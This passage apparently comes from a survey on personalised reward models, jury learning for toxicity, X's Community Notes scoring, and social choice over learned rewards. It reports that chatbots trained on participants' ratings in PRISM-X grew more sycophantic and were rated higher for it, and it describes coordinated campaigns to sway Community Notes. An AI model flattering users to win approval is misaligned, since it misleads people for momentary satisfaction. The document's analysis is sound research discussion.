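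In a smaller study using the same Reddit data, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) learned a vector for each of 21 raters, sorted the raters into two groups by their vectors and trained a reward model for each group. The group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for one pooled model. They call the work preliminary. All three figures are close to chance and well below the accuracy of Bose and colleagues' pooled model, so the study provides little evidence about what grouping would add to a good pooled model.

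### Brackets around the rejected answers

LoRe's 8.5-point lead on PRISM seemed to be the best evidence that personal weights help with real people. It was also surprising, because Bose and colleagues had fewer than four comparisons per person on average, yet they predicted new people's choices as accurately as those of people in the training data (71.0% for both).

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, reran the published code and found a formatting error. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, so rejected answers reached the network with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify the preferred answer by its lack of brackets, even in the test data, which had the same flaw. With the error, accuracy was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues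 formatted both answers the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe starts from.

They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that this error produced the published results. But the error does not explain every number. The published accuracy was 71%, not 98%, and if the pooled model received the same brackets, it should have benefited too. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat the Reddit test, but the PRISM result can no longer count as evidence for personal weights.

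### Separating the population from the person

Eldagla and colleagues went on to build a model that measures what the personal part contributes. LoRe gives each person a single set of weights, which mixes what she shares with everyone and what is particular to her. Reward Basis Decomposition splits the weights in two:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here e(x, y) is the frozen list of 4,096 numbers for an answer, and the columns of V are the basic rewards. The weights w̄ are the same for everybody, and δ_u is the adjustment added for person u. Either can be negative. If the only basic reward is for longer answers and w̄ is 0.4, someone with δ = −0.9 has a weight of −0.5 and prefers shorter answers. LoRe could not represent this person with one basic reward, because everybody's weight would be 1.

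The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two penalties,

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × the average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over all people.

The second penalty produces partial pooling by pulling each person towards the population unless their own choices justify a departure. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves a complete population model, which Eldagla and colleagues call the population direction. Comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the personal parts add.

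They applied this to two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, which has about 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 people who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225 per person.

For these 200 people, the original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, the new model about 67%, and LoRe about 61%. LoRe had fitted 99.5% of its training data, so it had evidently memorised individual comparisons. Deleting all the personal parts from the new model changed its accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the entire improvement came from the population direction. A gain like the two to five points that individual data brought in chess would have been easy to detect.

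Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the personal parts never helped, so the penalty was not the cause. The personal parts also didn't help for the 37 people who had made at least 250 comparisons. On both datasets, a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than the reward fitted to another person chosen at random.

Adapting the model to new people worked no better. The team fitted the model to 140 people, froze the shared parameters, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60.

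| Comparisons from each new person | Population direction alone | With a personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The personal part never improved predictions over the population direction alone, and it seemed to make them slightly worse when a new user had given only a few comparisons.

### Planting preferences to see if the method finds them

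A method that finds no personal preferences may be bad at finding them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data in which they knew people differed. They created 60 artificial people who each liked some qualities and disliked others, and had all of them judge the same answers. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while a reward fitted to each person predicted 91%.

In a second control, they planted a preference in the real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the 4,096 numbers, such as one associated with confident language, and removed the existing preference along it. They then changed the data so that half the people preferred more of it and half preferred less. With 15 comparisons per person, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so 15 comparisons can be enough to learn a person's preference.

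But the planted preferences were unusually easy to find. Even in the weaker of the two planted versions, the signal was half as large as the typical difference between two answers. The artificial people fell into only two groups with exactly opposite tastes, never judged pairs they were nearly indifferent about, and made no mistakes. Still, the method matched only about half of them to their own tastes rather than to someone else's. Real preferences could be weaker, more varied and less consistent. Eldagla and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to what their method could recover from these data.

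### Models that read a person's past choices

Some newer methods do not use a fixed vector. An in-context reward model takes a person's earlier comparisons as input and is supposed to infer her tastes from them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this inference by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on the earlier comparisons. The new labels describe someone with the opposite tastes, yet only 14% of the models' correct predictions changed. One model correctly predicted 97% of choices in its training data but only 53% in the test data. The researchers suspect that it relied on shortcuts, such as recognising a person by the questions she had asked.

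Their own method uses test-time training, which changes some of the model's weights for each person before it scores anything. For every past comparison, it updates a table of weights W in one step:

W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ summarise the preferred and rejected answers, η is a step size, and v is a direction the model associates with high rewards. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues analyse, an answer's score rises the more it resembles answers the person preferred and falls the more it resembles those she rejected. If k⁺ = (1, 0), k⁻ = (0, 1) and the new answer is (0.8, 0.3), the change in its score is proportional to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, or to −0.5 if the labels are swapped. In the swapping test, 78% of this method's correct predictions changed.

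The method also predicted choices far better than the alternatives, but none of the raters were real. These are the results with the smaller of two language models:

| Choices predicted | Two rater types | Four rater types | Mixtures of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| In-context reward model | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
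| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

In two of the three tests, the pooled model did no better than chance, so the simulated raters had essentially no common preferences for it to learn. The PRISM and Community Alignment raters had common preferences, and those accounted for all of Eldagla and colleagues' improvement. In the test with four rater types, where a pooled model could learn something, the gain shrank from 25 points to less than six. Wang and colleagues have shown that their method uses the direction of past choices, but this doesn't establish whether real people's past choices contain enough information for it to use.

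Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone are not enough for this kind of adaptation and that a model should also receive response times. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard psychological model that the authors use, the difference in reward between two options is

½ × (average choice) / (average response time),

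where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Suppose one pair of answers differs by 1 in reward and another by 3. The person picks the better answer 73% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second, and her average time falls from 0.23 to 0.15 units. The average choices are 0.46 and 0.91, and the formula returns 1 and 3.

The proof that choices are insufficient applies to a simplified network that must use one fixed linear rule to convert a person's average choices into her weights. It does not apply to logistic regression, which can recover the weights from enough varied choices if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Sun and colleagues tested 42 real people, who chose between foods rather than chatbot answers. For people unlike those in training, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 earlier choices. The paper does not compare this with a pooled model. Response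 times would probably be less informative for chatbot answers, because raters spend much of the time reading.

### The same people, two years later

In the most direct test, people judged a model that had learned from their own ratings. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants about two years after they had rated answers for the dataset. Each talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which.

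One version had a learned vector for each person. As in a reward-feature model, the vector was a weighted combination of shared components. Here, though, it became ten artificial "words" that the program placed before the person's prompt. The training method adjusts the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If y is the preferred answer and y′ the rejected one, the method defines a margin for person p,

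M(p) = β log[π(y | x, p)/π₀(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x, p)/π₀(y′ | x)],

where π is the chatbot during training, π₀ is the original chatbot and β is a constant. The margin grows as the chatbot becomes more likely to write y and less likely to write y′. The loss for one comparison is

−α log σ(M(p)) − (1 − α) log σ(M(0)),

where 0 stands for a generic person whose vector serves anyone the system doesn't know. A second version learned from the same ratings without any vectors, so this study does include a proper population model. A third was the original chatbot, and a fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

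| Version | Favourite after the first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original chatbot | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The vectors added a statistically significant 1.5 points (p = .035), but when participants ranked the four versions after longer conversations, the two trained versions did not differ significantly (p = .31). Even the 1.5 points may not come from personal information. Nobody tested the chatbot with another participant's vector, the control that showed how much of MIND MELD's advantage was unrelated to the individual teacher. The version with vectors also had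 a different training loss and extra parameters.

Personal descriptions did worse than no personalisation, largely because they led to shorter answers, which participants liked less. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and simple prompts, and expect such descriptions to work better with the strongest chatbots.

They also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four versions in much the same order as the real ones, but they were poor at predicting individual favourites. A simulated participant picked the real person's favourite 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the version that came first in its input as best 45% of the time, and the version that came last 7% of the time. Tests with simulated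 people can therefore be useful for comparing chatbots but misleading about whether a method serves individuals.

Both trained versions became more sycophantic than the untrained ones, and participants rated sycophantic answers higher. A vector fitted to quick ratings may therefore give a person what pleases her in the moment, just as a vector fitted to a reckless passenger's own driving would give her a car that drives recklessly. Participants were nevertheless much more comfortable with systems that learn from explicit ratings or stated wishes than with systems that infer their preferences from other data.

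### Why the personal part may have added nothing

The lack of personal gains on PRISM may reflect a lack of data, since Eldagla and colleagues had a median of only 15 held-out comparisons per person. Someone who picks the shorter answer 60% of the time will pick it nine times in 15 on average, while someone with no preference will pick it 7.5 times. The standard deviation is nearly two, so 15 comparisons are too few to tell these people apart reliably. With the 225 comparisons typical of Community Alignment, the expected counts are 135 and 112.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so a preference of this size should be visible. However, the model there learned from only 200 people, which may be too few, and Barreto and colleagues' bound implies that more comparisons from each person would not make up for a shortage of people.

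People's answers are also noisy. Kirk and colleagues' participants ranked and rated the four versions in the same session, but their top-ranked version was also their highest-rated one only 69% of the time. Their general wishes were much steadier, with 92% agreeing that the description of a good chatbot they had written two years earlier still applied. So a person may have lasting preferences that show only weakly in single choices. Eldagla and colleagues' main measure could miss such preferences because it counts only which answer gets the higher reward. If a personal part correctly lowers a prediction from 90% to 70%, accuracy stays the same.

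Another possibility is that raters do have individual preferences, but the features given to the model don't capture them. All of Eldagla and colleagues' results use frozen features from one reward model, whose own training may have discarded whatever people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues' failure with a pooled model's frozen features also supports this explanation. The planted preferences can't rule it out, because Eldagla and colleagues built them from the same reward model's features. A linear reward also can't represent someone who wants brief answers about cooking and long ones about grief, unless the features already combine length with subject. Training the features together with the raters' identities on the same data would test this explanation.

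A pooled model may also get some personal information from the prompts. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and people who ask about different things may want different kinds of answers. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can learn these patterns without knowing who is asking. That would leave less for a per-person vector to add.

Finally, people may largely agree about which chatbot answers are better. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own did (67.0% compared with 67.2%). The two halves therefore have similar average preferences, but individuals within each could still differ. About a third of the choices remain unexplained and could reflect noise, individual taste or both.

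The preferences that participants share may not extend far beyond them. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their participants, so the gap is not purely a difference in taste. But a newcomer who is given the population direction still gets the preferences of whoever supplied the data, and PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking.

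## Judging online posts: choosing a jury, or seeking agreement across viewpoints

A chatbot can answer each user differently, but a platform that removes a comment or attaches a correction to a post makes one decision for everybody. Even a perfect model of every rater would not settle whose judgement should count. In jury learning, whoever runs the system decides. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, uses a fixed rule based on agreement among people who usually disagree.

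### Predicting each rater's score

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people scored each comment's toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters each scored at least 20 comments. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. The usual procedure merges the five scores into one before training, which hides who disagreed.

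Gordon and colleagues' model keeps the scores separate and predicts each one from the comment's text, a personal vector for the rater, and vectors for the groups she belongs to. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers. The personal vector has 32 numbers. The group vectors cover gender, race, education, political affiliation, age, being a parent and the importance of religion. All Black raters share one group vector, for example, and all conservatives share another. Each group vector is fitted to scores from everybody in the group, so the personal vector has to account only for how a rater differs from her groups. Further layers combine the three inputs, so a rater's background can matter more for some comments than for others.

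On 5,000 comments that were not in the training data, a pooled model's predictions of a rater's score were off by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 with group vectors alone and to 0.61 in the full model, which adds personal vectors. Group membership therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The pooled model was much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

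This is a large gain for real people, whereas personal weights added nothing measurable when Eldagla and colleagues tested them on choices between chatbot answers. The kind of data may explain part of the difference. If a rater scores every comment one point higher than other people do, a pooled model's predictions for that rater are off by a point each time, and a single number per rater would correct them. In a choice between two answers, that number would apply to both and cancel out. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset in which one such offset per rater made predictions far more accurate. Their own vectors may therefore record a good deal of general harshness, but they did not compare the full model with one that had only offsets. They also tested the model on new comments but with raters already in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model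 would adapt to a new person.

### From twelve seats to a verdict

The operator then decides who sits on the jury:

1. The operator describes the person who should fill each of twelve seats, for instance "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
2. The program draws a rater from the dataset for each seat, predicts the score each would give the comment, and takes the mean.
3. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 means. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

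Using the median limits the damage if the model is badly wrong about a few people. The program also reports how many of the 100 juries reached the opposite verdict.

Another function finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Suppose the model predicts an average score of 0.6 from men and 1.4 from women, and the jury has eight men and four women. The mean is (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.4)/12 = 0.87, so the comment stays up. With seven men and five women the mean is 0.93, which is still too low. With six men and six women it is exactly 1, so replacing two men with women changes the verdict to toxic. The operator can also make the jury depend on the comment, for example by adding women when the subject is harassment of women.

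Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, nearly all of whom worked on the chat platform Discord, to each compose a jury for an imaginary social network, and could analyse 16 of the juries. In the original dataset, 74% of the raters of an average comment were White. The moderators gave about three quarters of the seats to people who were not White, 2.9 times their share in the dataset, and gave non-binary people 31.5 times their share. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

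With these juries, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the pooled model's. The changed verdicts tended to be on contested comments, where two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. But the moderators' choices do not explain all of the changes, because the two systems also differ in accuracy. When both predicted the average score of the same ten raters on each of 550 comments, jury learning was off by 0.27 and the pooled model by 0.41. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would have had to compare these juries' verdicts with jury learning's verdicts for a jury that matched the dataset. The paper does not report this comparison.

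### Who picks the jury, and whom the jurors represent

An operator can determine the verdict by choosing the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They say their method makes the process visible but does not guarantee a fair outcome. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try other compositions. They compare the arguments that could follow to a Batson challenge, in which a party in a US court objects that the other side removed jurors for a forbidden reason. In their example, the owner of a news-sharing site invites members to try out juries and agree on one.

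Publishing the composition helps only if those who object can change it, and on most platforms they can't. The reply is stronger as a criticism of present practice, since a pooled model also has a jury, made up of whoever signed up to rate comments, and that jury was 74% White. People would probably remain suspicious in either case. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) examined contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users, and several participants complained that platforms would pick moderators for their political views. Gordon and colleagues also see a risk that a company will blame the jury for unpopular decisions, and argue that the company should remain accountable.

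The other main objection is that a few people can't represent a group. Gordon and colleagues model individuals because a single "Black vote" or "conservative vote" would hide the disagreements within each group. Drawing 100 juries shows whether the verdict depends on which members are picked, and the interface shows where each juror falls within the group. The interface also rejects a jury if too few people in the dataset match the description.

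This answers the objection only for the people in the dataset. The test data included just 54 Hispanic conservative men, and drawing from them repeatedly can't show whether they resemble Hispanic conservative men in general. The jurors also never read the comment they judge. The model extrapolates from scores they once gave other comments, so they can't discuss the case, change their minds or refuse to take part. Gordon and colleagues intentionally leave out deliberation. They also warn that an attacker might recover jurors' private details, such as sexual orientation, from a system that needs these details to select jurors.

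### Support that viewpoint does not explain

In jury learning, a rater's vector serves to reproduce her judgement. In Community Notes, it serves to work out how much of her judgement to set aside. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows the note to everyone only if the ratings meet a standard that depends on who gave them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current formula for the rating that person u will give note n:

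r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

The constant μ is the same for all ratings. The intercept i_u is high for a lenient rater, and i_n is high for a note that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single viewpoint scale. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. Each person's vector therefore has two entries, one for leniency and one for viewpoint.

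The program receives neither the text of the notes nor anyone's politics. It fits all the numbers to the ratings by minimising

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²),

where r_un is the actual rating. If many people who like one set of notes dislike another, the fit improves when those people get factors of one sign and their opponents get the other. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so where both could explain a note's support, the fit favours viewpoint.

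Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty belong to a camp with a factor of +1, twenty belong to a camp with a factor of −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. Everyone in the larger camp rates note A as helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it as not helpful. In each camp, 40% of people rate note B as helpful and 60% rate it as somewhat helpful, so its average rating is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

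Without the penalties, note A must satisfy 0.2 + i + f = 1 for the larger camp and 0.2 + i − f = 0 for the smaller one. Adding the two equations gives i = 0.3, so f = 0.5. For note B, both camps' ratings equal 0.7, so i = 0.5 and f = 0.

| | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
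| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

X requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so note B passes and note A fails, even though A has the higher average. The intercept depends on the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, so the camp of eighty raters counts for no more than the camp of twenty. If we include the penalties and hold the raters' numbers fixed, the intercepts fall to 0.27 for A and 0.44 for B, so B still passes and A still fails.

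The scale seems to capture political viewpoint. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, fitted the model to 133 million ratings and compared the factors with the politicians that X users follow. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors of one sign, and 94.6% of those on Democrats' posts had the opposite sign. Across 13 countries, an account's position on the country's main political divide predicted the sign of its notes' factors with an average score of 0.808, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some countries, such as Japan and Brazil, the divide also reflected attitudes to elites. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version with two viewpoint scales, but X's main model uses one.

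### What a note needs before it appears

The heavy penalty on intercepts also means that a note needs many ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like about nine extra ratings in which people gave the note exactly the score expected of them. As with the counties in the radon data, a note with few ratings therefore stays close to the average. If r̄ is the mean amount by which its k ratings exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict, then

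i_n = r̄ × k/(k + 8.97).

Note B, whose r̄ is 0.5, would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40 if its raters came equally from both camps. It would need about 55 if four in five came from the larger camp, because viewpoint would account for some of its support in the model.

The formula has the odd consequence that a helpful rating can make a note fail. With 36 ratings, note B's intercept is 18/44.97 = 0.4003, just enough to pass. Suppose a very lenient rater, whose expected rating is 0.8, now rates it as helpful. Her rating is only 0.2 higher than expected, so the intercept falls to 18.2/45.97 = 0.396 and the note no longer passes.

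Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed every test in the main model except the intercept test. About a third of them would pass that too if they got enough additional ratings like those they already had. Many will never get those ratings, since 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no more from eligible raters after the first day. So some notes fail because they get too few ratings, rather than because raters disagree.

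X has changed the procedure several times. According to its documentation, a note that meets the standard waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. In March 2025, X extended that model to use ratings of other notes on the same post and sudden bursts of ratings. In November 2025, it added another scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation, links this change to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. A note's status becomes permanent when the note is two weeks old.

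The basic model rejects a note as "not helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or less, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). X also rejects a note when at least three raters on each side have judged it and neither side finds it helpful on the whole. Notes that meet neither the standard for acceptance nor the one for rejection stay labelled "needs more ratings" and hidden from ordinary users.

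Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that for five notes X published earlier. The comparison covers support, opposition and numbers of raters, each counted separately for the two sides. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X showed. Randomly selected raters rated the added notes helpful about as often as the notes that only X's system published (85.8% and 86.5% of ratings).

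### What notes achieve, and where they fail to appear

Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and another in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But notes tend to appear late. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in early 2025, half of the notes X showed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement came before its note.

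Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading, rejected 2.8%, and never reached a decision on the other 85.2%. X showed a smaller share of the notes about elections.

| Election | Election notes that X showed | All notes that X showed in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
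| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the share was 39%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the rule leaves divisive posts uncorrected by design. Their figures alone don't prove that good notes failed, because election notes may contain more opinion or mistakes than notes about scams.

A case from June 2026 is clearer because the facts were easy to check. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his, and he had received 21,870 votes in the two updates, more than either main rival. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views. Fifty-one correctly called the claim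 false, but X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no consensus among raters.

In the model, these notes are like note A. If one camp rates a correction as helpful and the other rejects it, the correction's intercept stays low whether or not it is true, because the formula has no term for accuracy. A camp that is determined to believe a claim can therefore block its correction. The problem extended beyond Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November midterm elections.

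Lowering the standard might make the programme less credible. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* suggests that people may trust Community Notes partly because it rarely covers divisive subjects, and that showing more notes could reduce that trust. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, has the same difficulty. According to Laprevotte, it published only 6% of proposed notes, and the Oversight Board has serious doubts about how far notes can address harmful misinformation.

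AI systems that write notes may make the gap wider. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes one built on X's Grok models. It favours posts where a note is most likely to reach helpful status, and it deletes notes unlikely to reach it. This saves raters' time, but it probably also steers the system away from posts that divide people. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reports that X, which set the standard for notes, also runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

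### Organised rating

When a rule depends on ratings, people have a reason to organise them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on X as not helpful. The note had been visible, and it lost its status after about a day. The appeal may not have been the cause, since notes also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and a second one.

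Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the algorithm with artificial raters. They found that it suppresses many helpful notes, and that a coordinated minority can suppress more. Organised accounts can also promote a note by imitating agreement between the camps. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, which include detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before settling a note's status.

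Another defence is to ignore some raters. Truong and colleagues describe a filter that drops people whose ratings repeatedly conflict with the final status of notes. People can also lose their influence as raters because of the notes they write. Under a 2024 version of the rules in X's *Contributor scores*, a writer's score is the share of her notes that reached helpful status minus five times the share that X rejected. If the score is negative, her ratings don't count in the second round of scoring. For example, a writer with twenty notes, of which two reached helpful status and one was rejected, scores 0.10 − 5 × 0.05 = −0.15, so her ratings don't count in that round.

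These filters resemble ILEED, which treated drivers who disagreed with the majority as unskilled. The danger is smaller here because a note gets a final status only when raters on both sides broadly agree, so rating divisive notes along party lines counts little against a rater. People who disagree with both sides don't have this protection. The remaining raters have equal influence once the model has accounted for viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes adding a measure of each rater's quality, which would make the model even more like ILEED.

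### A chosen jury or a fixed rule

Under jury learning, a jury would have reached a verdict on the notes about Pratt's votes even if it split seven to five, whereas Community Notes leaves a post uncorrected when the camps disagree. But somebody would have had to choose the jurors, and Pratt's supporters could have accused that person of rigging the result. Much of the appeal of Community Notes is that no one at X picks the raters of a particular note.

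The rule is still a choice about whose judgement counts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X decides how much divisive content will go uncorrected when it sets the threshold and the penalties. X also decided that agreement between opposing camps matters more than the number of people in each. That protects the smaller camp from being outvoted, but only for the division the model has learned.

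Suppose a tenth of the raters in each camp belong to a small religious minority, and a note misrepresents their faith. Those raters all rate it as not helpful, and everyone else rates it as helpful. Its average rating is then 0.9 in both camps, so with the earlier numbers and no penalties its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, well above the threshold. The note counts as having broad agreement across viewpoints because the model's scale does not capture the difference between the minority and everyone else. With jury learning, an operator could give members of that minority half the seats whenever a post concerns their faith, if the dataset recorded people's religion and the operator thought to consider it.

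## Combining many learned preferences into one decision

Even if a system learned every person's reward function correctly, it would still have to choose between people whose wants conflict. How serious the conflict is depends on whether the system can make a different decision for each person.

### Personal decisions and shared ones

A chatbot can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, so neither has to accept the other's preference. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simple example with two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same random mixture of the two, yields an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite yields 1.

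Other decisions are the same for everyone they affect. A street has one speed limit, even if its residents have different reward functions. If a self-driving car cuts in sharply because its passenger likes to drive that way, the driver behind has to brake. A chatbot's answer can also harm someone outside the conversation, for example by helping a user find a former partner who is hiding from him. A per-person vector that works well makes this worse, because it fits the answer more closely to the user's wishes and contains nothing about the former partner's.

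*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) compares the two kinds of decision to a group choosing a restaurant. A group that disagrees can split up and eat in two places, but a national government that adopts one AI system for all its citizens can't split them up this way. Separate systems with different goals may also conflict. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) adds that a developer needs a shared policy when the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, or when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than taste.

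### Three people and two options

Take a shared decision between options A and B, with these rewards:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the rewards selects B. A majority vote selects A by two to one. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person selects B, because the lowest reward is 0 under B and −4 under A. A fourth rule rescales each person's rewards so that her best option counts as 1 and her worst as 0, then adds them up. This selects A, which gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while B gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. All four rules use the same rewards, so more accurate rewards would not settle the disagreement.

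With two options, equalising the scales always gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose we add a compromise, C, worth 0.9 to persons 1 and 2 and −0.1 to person 3. A majority still prefers A to either alternative, but C has the highest sum (1.7) and the highest total on equalised scales (2.78, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B). Maximising the lowest reward still selects B, which, compared with C, spares person 3 a loss of 0.1 but leaves each of the others 0.9 worse off.

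### What a learned reward of −4 means

The example treats −4 as a loss four times the size of a gain of 1, but rewards learned from comparisons may not measure size in this way. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between two rewards means that a person picks the option with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises more generally against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

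We can separate the two things that a gap mixes together by writing

P(p prefers A to B) = σ(β_p [u_p(A) − u_p(B)]),

where u_p is how much person p values each option and β_p is how reliably her choices follow her values. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a slope of this kind to represent a rater's ability. The comparisons determine only the product. Person 3 would pick B 98% of the time if she had ordinary reliability and a difference of 4 at stake, but also if she had a difference of 1 at stake and were four times as reliable. In the second case, all three people care equally, the true sum for A is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and A should win. Adding learned rewards can therefore give decisive raters more weight than hesitant ones who care just as much.

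People who answer more questions also count for more in the sum, because their fitted gaps are larger. If a person picks the same option every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite without a penalty on large rewards. With a penalty of half the squared gap, the fitted gap is 0.4 after one comparison, 1.6 after ten and 3.4 after a hundred.

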